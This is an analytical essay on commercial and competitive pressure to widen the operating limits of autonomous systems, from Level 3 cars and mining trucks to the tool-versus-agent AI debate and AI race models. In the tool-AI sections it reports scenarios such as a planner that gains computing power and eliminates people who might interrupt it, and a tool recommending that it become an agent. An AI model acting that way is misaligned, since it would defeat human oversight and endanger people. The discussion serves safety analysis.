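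By November the tone had changed, and the technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' actual needs. The Chinese report of that meeting, 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), describes a plan to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. The two statements may reflect a change of plan, or one of them may have been reported imprecisely.

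BMW's system, Personal Pilot L3, did not last as long. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes it as a €6,000 option, available only in Germany, for use on motorways with separated carriageways at up to 60 kilometres per hour (37 mph). Unlike its rivals, it worked in the dark. According to BMWBlog, it could not handle construction zones, toll plazas, rain or wintry weather below 3°C, among other conditions. Two years after launch, BMW left it out of the new version of the 7 Series. Joachim Post, who heads research and development, said that demand was too low for BMW to make a profit, and that the company would return to higher levels of automation once it had a feasible business model.

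In February 2025 Stellantis said the Level 3 part of its AutoDrive programme was ready for deployment, and promised drivers that they could watch films or catch up on email. Six months later it had shelved the technology without ever selling it. Three people familiar with the matter blamed high costs, technical challenges and doubts about consumer appetite, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). The company cited "limited market demand" and maintained that the technology was available. Stellantis was short of money at the time, so it might have cut even a more promising programme.

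### Wide scope with a driver

Both German companies replaced these systems with Level 2 ones, which the driver must supervise at all times. The replacements do less for the driver but work in far more places.

| System | Where it works | Top speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US (Level 3) | Approved freeways in two states, in daytime traffic jams and good weather | 40 mph | $2,500 a year |
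| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany (Level 3) | The whole Autobahn, under certain conditions | 59 mph | From €5,950 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany (Level 3) | Divided motorways, day or night, outside roadworks and bad weather | 37 mph | €6,000, later €5,110 |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro (Level 2) | The whole route, including city traffic | Varies with the road | $3,950 for three years in the US |
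| BMW Symbiotic Drive (Level 2) | Motorways, with some city functions such as stopping at red lights | 81 mph | €1,450 |

The Mercedes price comes from Claims Journal (2026), which expected a US launch during 2026. The launch has slipped, and DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that some Californian owners will get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the country will follow in spring 2027. A companion feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways at up to 85 miles per hour. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that Germany will get the highway feature at the end of 2026 and the city version in the first half of 2027.

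Some rough arithmetic, with invented driving habits, suggests why the narrow product was hard to sell. An American who drives 300 hours a year and spends 5% of them in the jams where Drive Pilot works would get 15 hours of freedom from watching the road, at about $167 an hour. If Assist Pro is useful for half of this person's driving, it costs about $9 an hour. An hour of supervised driving is worth less to the driver, who can't read a book during it, but Drive Pilot is the better buy only if that hour is worth less than about a nineteenth of an unsupervised one. Drive Pilot would cost less per hour for a commuter who sits in traffic every day, but there may be too few such commuters who also want an S-Class.

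Narrowing the operating scope saves on testing, but the hardware costs almost as much and the company has much less use to charge for. A Level 3 car needs a second set of steering and braking actuators and a backup electrical system so that it stays controllable if something fails while the driver is looking elsewhere. Mercedes also fitted Drive Pilot with lidar, which measures distance by laser, microphones to detect sirens, and a sensor in the wheel well to detect a wet road. The car needs nearly all of this hardware whether the system runs for 15 hours a year or 150.

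The carmakers broadly believe that buyers chose a wide scope with a human responsible over a narrow scope without one. They are probably right, but the two options also differed in price and availability. BMW charges €1,450 for its Level 2 system on the iX3, an electric SUV, less than a third of what it asked for Level 3 on the 7 Series, so price alone might account for many of the buyers. Mercedes has sold Assist Pro in China since late 2025, but its drivers elsewhere have barely had a chance to choose it. The withdrawals are therefore better evidence of what the companies could not sell than of how much people like the replacement.

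### Lidar, liability and the law

Besides customers' indifference to a narrow product, the collapse of a supplier also played a part, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes bought its lidar from Luminar but ended the contract because Luminar had not met its terms, which left Mercedes without a key sensor even before Luminar went bankrupt. This may explain the timing at Mercedes, but it is a less convincing explanation for the whole industry, since BMW and Stellantis also complained about demand. Mercedes had called lidar essential for Level 3, whereas the published sensor lists for Assist Pro contain only cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. WardsAuto describes a lidar in the new suite, but this seems to be a mistake.

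Regulation had some effect, especially in America, where Mercedes told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state was complex. In Europe, according to S&P Global, an international rule now allows Level 3 at up to 130 kilometres per hour, but each country has to write it into national law and only a few have done so. Level 2 systems are much easier to get approved. But Germany already allowed 130 when Mercedes raised its system's limit to 95, and Mercedes said it aimed to reach 130 by the end of the decade. On the Autobahn, the company's own technology limited the system's speed more than regulation did.

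Liability is harder to separate from scope. The manufacturer is responsible for the driving while a Level 3 system is on, and S&P Global gives this as a reason why the systems had such tight limits. A carmaker that will have to pay for crashes restricts when its system can be used, for example by excluding rain, which makes the system safer but less worth buying. At Level 2 the driver is responsible, so the company can offer city streets and motorways in many countries without taking on the same liability. S&P Global concludes that the early Level 3 systems worked technically but were "commercially unsustainable". It expects Level 3 to grow slowly through 2030, with better prospects later as sensors and computing get cheaper.

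TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) also raises a problem that a price cut would not solve. A Level 3 system has to return control to a driver who may be absorbed in a film, and the firm thinks BMW managed this handover problem without really solving it. A narrow scope makes the problem worse because the car reaches its limits more often. The driver has to stop watching and take the wheel each time the traffic clears or rain starts.

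The carmakers' experience counts somewhat against the substitution claim but does not refute it. Premise 3 failed, since Mercedes and BMW could not make a business out of the value inside the limits. They responded by putting the driver back in charge and opening up nearly the whole road network under the driver's supervision, rather than by letting unsupervised cars go faster in worse weather than the evidence justified. The newer systems encounter many more unfamiliar situations than Drive Pilot did. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes a 45-minute test loop in San Francisco on which the Mercedes dealt with a double-parked truck and a reckless scooter rider, but Bierenkoven had to take over at a construction zone. Safety in such cases depends on the driver paying attention, so the carmakers have replaced a limit on the system's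 surroundings with a limit on its independence.

Carmakers could also afford to scale back automation. Drive Pilot was an option on expensive cars that Mercedes would sell anyway. A company that sells only driverless rides cannot put a driver back in every car without abandoning what investors funded it to do. If it earns too little within its operating limits, it has to widen them or find more money.

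### Where all the work is inside the fence

Some narrow systems are very profitable. In an open-pit mine, haul trucks carry rock from a digger to a crusher or a waste heap and drive back, on roads that the mining company owns. Every trip begins and ends inside the fence, so p and p² are both 1. Rio Tinto, which runs driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia, estimated that each one worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a conventional truck, with loading and hauling costs around 15% lower per unit. These figures are old and come from the company itself. Even so, 700 extra hours a year would spread the price of sensors and backup brakes over far more use than the handful of hours that a Drive Pilot owner might spend in suitable traffic.

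Warehouses have a similar advantage. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and it is unlikely to have built so many if they lost money. A port truck that shuttles along one prescribed route can also pay for itself, if its customer wants only that route. In each case the operator is cutting its own costs and has chosen limits that fit a job it already had. A carmaker or taxi company, by contrast, sells to the public, whose journeys depend on where they live and work.

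A mine owner has little reason to send its trucks beyond the gate, because there is no ore there. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to satisfy at a mine than in a city. But once the firm that supplies the driving software has equipped the large mines, it has to grow through quarries, building sites and eventually public roads, where the people nearby have not agreed to stay out of the way.

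## The argument that tool AIs lose to agents

Mines and warehouses can keep limits on their autonomous systems because all the work falls within those limits. Since about 2011, AI researchers have argued over a much tighter limit, under which even very capable systems would be tool AIs that leave every action to people. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would erode this limit, because somebody can always do better by letting the system act. If that is right, operators of driverless taxis and office agents may also find their limits hard to keep.

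### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to find a way to give a very capable agent safe goals. Karnofsky thought it had neglected tool AI, which he considered an easier option. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

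*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposts this part of the critique, describes tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky believed they could separate the two steps in nearly all software of the time, and expected the same of much more capable AI. Such a tool might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but nothing in its instructions would favour a misleading summary.

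One objection was that good plans need fresh data, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky would allow a tool a few approved ways of getting data, such as Google queries, and have it recommend anything further to a person. People could drop particular review steps once those steps were clearly working as intended. This would widen the tool's scope in stages, so even the main advocate of tool AI did not expect the human role to stay fixed.

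Karnofsky also considered the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone who did so would be defying conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This now looks like the weakest part of the case, because it treats agents as the work of a reckless few. By 2025 the largest AI companies were promoting them as the next big product. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites announcements that year from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and explains that users want agents and investors are excited about them.

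### Yudkowsky and Bostrom reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in 2012 that most software does not advise anyone. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and factory robots move on their own rather than displaying movements for a worker to carry out. Programs that present options to people are easy to notice because they are the ones with a screen. In Yudkowsky's view, designers involve a person when the advice is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't.

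Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool would be much easier to make safe, though he did not completely deny that it might be somewhat safer. Google Maps can explain a route by drawing it, but a far more capable planner might recommend a DNA sequence, saying its protein would cure cancer. If nobody can check how the protein will fold, the user has to take the answer on trust. The designers could require plans that people understand, but a system that selects for what people accept may end up choosing persuasive plans over good ones. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16*, summarizes this part of the reply as saying that a tool AI that avoids catastrophe is not that easy to specify formally.

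Gwern quotes at length from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which focuses on how a tool AI works internally. To be useful on hard problems, the tool has to search a huge number of possible plans, and a powerful search may return one its makers would never have considered. Bostrom gives the example of a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who might interrupt it. A sophisticated search might also plan its own steps, including what data to gather, and by then the software is starting to work like an agent. Bostrom thinks that if this is likely to happen anyway, programmers should build an agent openly, so that they can more easily see which criteria will determine its output.

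Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, adds in *Tools want to become agents* that a capable tool is often the most useful resource its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan it could recommend is therefore to turn it into an agent with that goal. This assumes the tool can reason about its own use, but owners can reach the same conclusion without its help. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described routinely writing programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing damage had taken the administrator long experience and many errors.

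Most of these replies concern whether a tool would be safe, not whether people would keep using one. Grace notes that if humans are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate every part of a decision.

### What the human step costs

Gwern's essay, which first appeared in 2016, develops that remark into a full argument. Its main premises are roughly these:

- Customers want results, and advice is only a means to them. People who ask Google Maps for a route would rather arrive without having to drive.
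- A person who has to approve each action slows the whole process, and this matters more as the AI gets faster.
- As the AI gets better, the person also stops improving its decisions and starts to make them worse.
- An agent can do anything a tool can, and can also choose its data, computation and experiments, so it will become more intelligent.

The first three premises are about economics and the last is about intelligence. Gwern concludes that users of agents will outcompete users of tools on both counts, unless the agents are considerably worse in some other way.

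The premise about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If human review takes a share h of the total time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the process speeds up by a factor of at most 1/h. When review takes half the time, the whole can at most double in speed, however fast the machine gets. Removing the review altogether speeds the process up by 1/(1 − h). If review takes 10% of the time, that is 1/0.9, so output rises by about 11%. (Gwern gives 10% as the maximum, which is the time saved.)

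The saving grows as the machine improves, even if the reviewer works no more slowly than before. In this invented example, a person takes ten minutes to check each job:

| Machine's time per job | Time with review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 11 times |

A company in the top row has little reason to drop the review. A company in the bottom row could do eleven times as much by dropping it, although only the machine's speed differs between the rows.

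The law limits how fast a single job can go, but a company with many jobs can hire more reviewers. In the bottom row, ten people checking in parallel could keep up with one machine, so the company would mainly have to pay their wages and accept a ten-minute delay on each job. That delay may be tolerable for insurance claims but is unworkable in high-frequency trading, where an opportunity may last for microseconds. A company can also check only a sample of jobs. If it reviews one in ten, the average time in the bottom row falls from eleven minutes to two, which is nine-tenths of the time it would save by dropping review entirely. Sampling is sensible where each unreviewed mistake does little damage, as in the low-stakes settings that Christiano describes. Companies are therefore under the most pressure to cut human review where delay is expensive, but the danger of cutting it depends on how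 much damage a single mistake can do.

Gwern's best evidence that human involvement eventually makes decisions worse comes from "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the computer did most of the playing, and the human chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help with preparation, such as looking for new openings.

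Chess is unusually favourable to the machine, though. The rules cover every possible position, the worst a mistake can do is lose a game, and players can compare the results of thousands of games to see whether the human helps. Gwern also mentions airline accidents, most of which involve human error, and considers it unclear whether pilots make flying safer on balance. Accident records are not enough to settle this, because they include the crashes pilots caused but omit most of those they prevented. In settings with many unfamiliar situations, a person may remain useful long after the machine is better at routine work.

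People are good reviewers only while they pay attention and keep up their skills. The more they trust a system, the less carefully they check it, and Gwern compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions blindly. An operator can then argue for abolishing review because it no longer catches mistakes, even though the system may still be making mistakes that the reviewers have stopped noticing.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

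The half of the argument about intelligence begins with what Gwern calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to take no actions except communicating, in which case it is a tool. Tools are therefore a subset of agents, and the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operates long enough for the gains from trying things out to outweigh the losses.

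The proof is valid, but it compares only the best member of each group. The same reasoning shows that the worst agent is at least as bad as the worst tool. A company gets whatever its engineers can build, so it has to consider the range of possible results, including rare disasters. Gwern's own example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. High-frequency traders cannot put many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, people may not understand the problem in time to stop the losses.

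How much a company cares about such disasters depends on who pays for them. Suppose an agent would earn a firm $50 million a year more than a tool, but would carry a 5% annual chance of a $2 billion accident. The expected cost of accidents is $100 million a year, so the tool is better for society. But if the firm would go bankrupt after losing $500 million, its own expected loss is only $25 million a year, and the agent looks more profitable. Requiring the firm to insure against the full $2 billion would reverse the decision. Competition favours agents only if they are still more profitable after the firm subtracts the costs it has to bear, and the law can change those costs.

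Another reason Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent is that learning is faster when the learner chooses what to look at. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue fails. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 tests. A system that chooses each temperature after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about ten. Real problems are messier, but an adaptive experiment often needs far fewer observations than one with a fixed plan.

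The essay lists many other choices that improve performance. A network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute. During training, software can select the most informative examples, and it can also search for better network designs. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games of Go, then surpassed people by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games.

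Yet most of these choices do not require permission to act in the outside world. Language models that only answer questions also use a mechanism called attention to concentrate on parts of their input, and AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. Developers can therefore train a system by letting it act inside their own computers and then sell it as a tool. The advantage of agents is harder to reproduce in real-world experiments, but a tool can still propose an experiment for a person to run. This is slower, so the economic half of the argument still applies.

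Gwern would answer that the line between a system and its surroundings is not so clean, and uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue this. Many drivers follow Google Maps without thinking, so its suggestions change the traffic it then measures. Google presumably also tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. Together, the product and its drivers act on the world and adjust to the results, though each driver sees only a suggested route. This seems right, and it means that withholding the power to act limits a tool less when a billion users follow its suggestions than when its only users are a few sceptical experts.

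The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the intelligence half of the argument on different grounds. He argues that prediction on static data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, because a developer cannot take trillions of training steps if the system has to act and wait for a reward each time. On this view, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, combined a large "intelligence forklift", which used 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter that turned it into a useful chatbot. Large predictors would then serve as tools that supply the intelligence, and agents would put it to use.

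The 99.9% figure applies to models of that generation. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, has probably taken a larger share since then. But even if Barak's description still holds, it gives little reason to expect that tools will stay tools. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and does not claim that tools alone can bring the same economic benefits. If nearly all the expense goes into the predictor, turning a finished predictor into an agent is cheap, and its owner can do it whenever customers ask.

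### Designs that stay restricted

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, rather than the usual picture of a single mind pursuing goals. Together the services could do anything a general intelligence could, including developing new ones. A service may act within its task, so the limit on it resembles an operational design domain (ODD) more than a ban on acting. Gwern summarises the economic claim as a prediction that narrow systems will win despite the benefits of agency.

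Bostrom had argued five years earlier that writing special software for every task in a modern economy would be infeasible. The work would take so long that some of the tasks would change before it was finished, so a system that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's answer is to automate the development of services as well. So far, the leading developers have put most of their effort into general-purpose models, which favours Bostrom's view of how companies would build AI. But companies can still deploy these models for narrow tasks. An airline that gives a general model two tools and a cap on refunds has made something close to one of Drexler's services, although the airline can widen the task far more easily than if the model had been trained only for that task.

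A narrow service can also serve the wrong end. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report observes that such services would naturally be better at maximising clicks or profits than at vaguer tasks such as providing real value to users. YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that took account of the later effects of its recommendations, according to Gwern. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the company could now lead users "toward a different state". The system still operated within the same limits, but it had become more of an agent.

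"Scientist AI", from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a stricter design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, pursuit of goals, and the range of actions available. Limiting a system's environment reduces its range of actions, while Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and remove the goals. One component generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system could help scientists, check actions that agents propose, and assist research on building more capable AI safely.

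The paper claims that this would preserve many of the benefits of AI, particularly in science. It partly answers the intelligence half of Gwern's argument, since a system that can estimate its own uncertainty can identify the most informative experiment without being an agent that runs experiments. But the paper accepts that many human tasks require agency. It also describes how somebody could undo the restriction by repeatedly asking the system how to achieve a goal, following its answer and feeding back the result. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and countries selects for more agentic systems, and they consider global coordination the only solution. They hope safer ways of getting the benefits would make coordination easier.

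Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply a formal safety argument for the predictor at the centre of the design. Its training data keeps "someone claimed X" separate from X itself, so that it learns to explain what people write without imitating them. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people use it. The main theorem limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

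probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem groups all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training might accidentally raise that share. In a hypothetical case where R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C should both be small but does not measure them for a real system.

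The theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, as a predictor with a hidden agenda would have to make. It does not cover unintentional mistakes, human misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. A taxi's misjudgement of a flooded road is an unintentional mistake, so a guarantee like this would do little to support premise 1, that the system behaves acceptably inside its limits.

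LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and concluded that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true, an accurate predictor could lose customers to a product that also does the work. Bengio and colleagues write that competitive performance depends on separate premises, and the experiments to test the paper's assumptions are still proposals. The design also gives up one of the advantages that Gwern attributes to agents, because the predictor cannot learn from the observed consequences of its predictions as it goes along. Developers may add those consequences to the data for a later training run.

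Scientist AI may be most competitive as a check on agents. In the bottom row of the table above, replacing the ten-minute human review with a six-second automatic one would reduce the time per job from 11 minutes to 1.1. The operator would keep nearly all the agent's speed and still have its work reviewed. But the operator would then be making an agent safer rather than restricting itself to tools. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions, so it apparently doesn't expect prediction alone to be enough either.

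### A pressure without a timetable

Gwern's conclusion is more modest than the essay's title. Gwern writes that legal regulation, fear of very bad outcomes, and the worry that many copies of a system could fail together "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." The argument does give grounds to expect such pressure. When the burden of getting a person's approval outweighs its benefit to the operator, the operator has a reason to stop requiring it, and that reason gets stronger as the AI improves. The argument does not show that every operator will act on that reason, or predict when any will.

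The history since 2016 is consistent with a commercial pressure toward agents whose timing is uncertain. High-frequency traders had stopped approving individual trades before the essay appeared, but the most widely used AI systems of the early 2020s were chatbots that mostly answered questions, and large companies began to push agents hard only around 2025. Safety concerns may have contributed to the delay, but a simpler explanation is that earlier models were too unreliable to do long tasks unsupervised. If so, companies mostly limited their systems to answering questions because they had little to gain from letting them do more, and other operators that have kept a limit for years may also have had little reason to lift it.

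### What carries over to a geofence

A driverless taxi is already an agent, since nobody approves each turn of the wheel. With the human step mostly removed, the remaining limits are on where and when the taxi drives. The economic half of the argument applies directly to these limits, as the slow trips across Phoenix showed.

Yet saving on human labour can also lead companies to keep limits narrow. Suppose cars need a remote assistant for 1% of their driving time in dry weather and 10% in snow. Ignoring queues, one assistant can serve 100 cars in dry weather but only ten in snow. At $30 an hour, the cost of assistance rises from $0.30 to $3 per car per hour of driving. A company that extends its service to snow gains trips but has to bring back some of the labour it had cut. Until the system's judgment improves, companies have to trade wide scope against full independence, which is also why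 the German carmakers put the driver back in charge when they opened up more roads.

The superset argument also applies to scope. A taxi allowed to drive anywhere could still stay on its old streets, so the best unrestricted taxi is at least as good as the best restricted one. But this depends on the taxi correctly identifying which roads to avoid. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood and drove on, and a wider choice of roads would not have helped it. Gwern's condition that an agent must learn when not to act means that a taxi must detect when it is at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD).

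The intelligence half of the argument applies here mainly through data. A company that operates in more places collects more kinds of surprises to train on, such as snow, which a fleet confined to Phoenix wouldn't encounter. But if there are as many kinds as in Koopman's heavy-tailed example, even another billion miles would reveal only about 1% more of them. A company can usually learn more about snow by choosing where to test, as in the glue example, and it can do this with a trained driver behind the wheel or in simulation.

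Better judgment therefore requires wider testing, but not necessarily wider commercial service. However, a million hours of testing with drivers paid $30 an hour costs $30 million in wages alone, while the same hours with paying passengers and no driver bring in revenue. A company short of money has a reason to open the service first and collect data from its customers' trips.

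## Rivalry and the limits companies set for themselves

Premise 4 is that an operator's limits widen no faster than the evidence of safety. If nobody outside the company can enforce the limits, whether the premise holds depends on how long the company is willing to wait, and waiting costs money. Suppose a taxi company could open night-time freeway service now or after another year of testing. Opening now would earn it an extra $20 million but cause $30 million of expected harm, mostly to people in other cars. If the company expects to pay $10 million in settlements, it expects to gain $10 million by opening early, even though the expected harm exceeds the extra $20 million it would earn.

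Some companies would wait to widen their vehicles' operating scope despite commercial pressure, because their managers are cautious or care about the people in other cars. Competition makes waiting harder, since a company that waits may lose customers it already has.

### Two taxi companies and a freeway

In this invented example, companies A and B each earn $100 million a year within their present limits, and either could widen them before the evidence justifies it. Widening brings in $10 million from new trips, plus $30 million from the other company's customers if that company has not widened too. But the extra crashes put people off driverless taxis, which costs both companies $15 million for each one that widens. Their annual profits, in millions of dollars, are:

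| | B keeps its limits | B widens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | A 100, B 100 | A 55, B 125 |
| A widens | A 125, B 55 | A 80, B 80 |

Both companies would earn more if neither widened its operating scope ($100 million each) than if both did ($80 million each). But A earns $25 million more by widening, whether B holds back ($125 million instead of $100 million) or widens too ($80 million instead of $55 million), and the same is true of B. Unless they can bind each other to hold back, both will widen. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

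The table leaves out the harm to other people, which in this example is $50 million a year for each company that widens. If courts make the companies pay for all of it, A earns only $75 million by widening alone, so it keeps its limits, and so does B. Widening stops being profitable even with partial payment, once a company expects to pay for more than half of the harm it causes.

Liability would also let the companies widen later, when their cars are better. If new software cut the harm to $5 million per company and the cost of lost riders to $1 million, both would widen and earn $103 million each after paying for the harm. But at levels of harm in between, both companies can still widen and end up worse off, because $30 million of the $40 million that a company gains by widening alone is business taken from its rival. With harm of $20 million and a lost-rider cost of $6 million, each company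 still gains $14 million by widening, even after paying for all the harm, so both widen and end up with $78 million each.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the same two causes in a model of three AI labs during the period when AI takes over AI research. The labs race partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates, and partly because they are competing for commercial leadership. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but a common rule on how much computing power goes into research would extend it to 69 months. On average, competition for leadership accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not estimates for real labs, but the results suggest that liability alone could leave much of the pressure in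 place.

Liability also deters a company less when the company cannot pay for the harm, as with the $2 billion accident in the earlier example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors in October 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### When rivals can restrain each other

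Real companies compete in the same market year after year, so each can threaten to widen its system's operating scope if the other does. In the payoff table, a company that widens first gains $25 million in the first year and loses $20 million in every later year, once its rival has followed. Widening first is unprofitable if the company values next year's profit at 56% or more of this year's, as nearly any company would. If the rival takes two years to notice, the threshold rises to about 75%.

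Rivals can see a taxi company's service area in its app, so they would probably notice a wider geofence within days. The permissions inside a customer's software are harder to observe, and an AI developer may use a new model for months before anyone outside hears of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that this kind of secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

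In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm can gain by leaving alone. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and when the risk is high enough, only mutual restraint is.

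This is fairly encouraging about catastrophes but discouraging about ordinary accidents. A taxi stuck in a flood does not threaten to put every taxi company out of business, so fear of such an accident gives rivals little reason to hold back. The firms in the model also ignore harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account.

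### The race to the precipice

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

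A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs it ε/n. The team keeps cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

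s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases safety, because a team's capability then matters more and the team gains less from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the risk when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

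| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about rivals is harmful, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions until the rival has nothing to gain by cutting its own. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

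This depends on the highest-scoring team always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their races differ in decisiveness, m, which determines how much a lead counts. A team ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 10. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that, unless the race is highly decisive, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less.

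Being first is probably not very decisive in most markets for autonomous systems. A taxi company that opens freeway service six months after its rival can still win riders, so it has less reason to take a serious risk to be first. Developers who expect AI to speed up their own research may see their race as more like the one in the original model.

A company that has fallen behind may be the first to drop a limit. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. These were people playing a game, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers and boards. In theory, some laggards also have a reason to be careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is not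 very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Spending safety on scope

Better technology does not necessarily make a race between companies safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues in which companies can use a safety breakthrough to take more risk. Researchers call this risk compensation, and people do it in other activities as well. It usually cancels only part of a safety device's benefit, but competition between companies can cancel all of it.

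The same can happen with operating limits. Suppose the developer of the system in the earlier table of failures makes it ten times better at handling unfamiliar situations, and the operator then opens enough new territory to raise the share of unfamiliar situations from 0.1% to 1%. The overall failure rate stays at 2.0 per million situations. Serving more customers at the same failure rate may well be worthwhile, but nobody is safer, and the number of failures rises because the system does more work.

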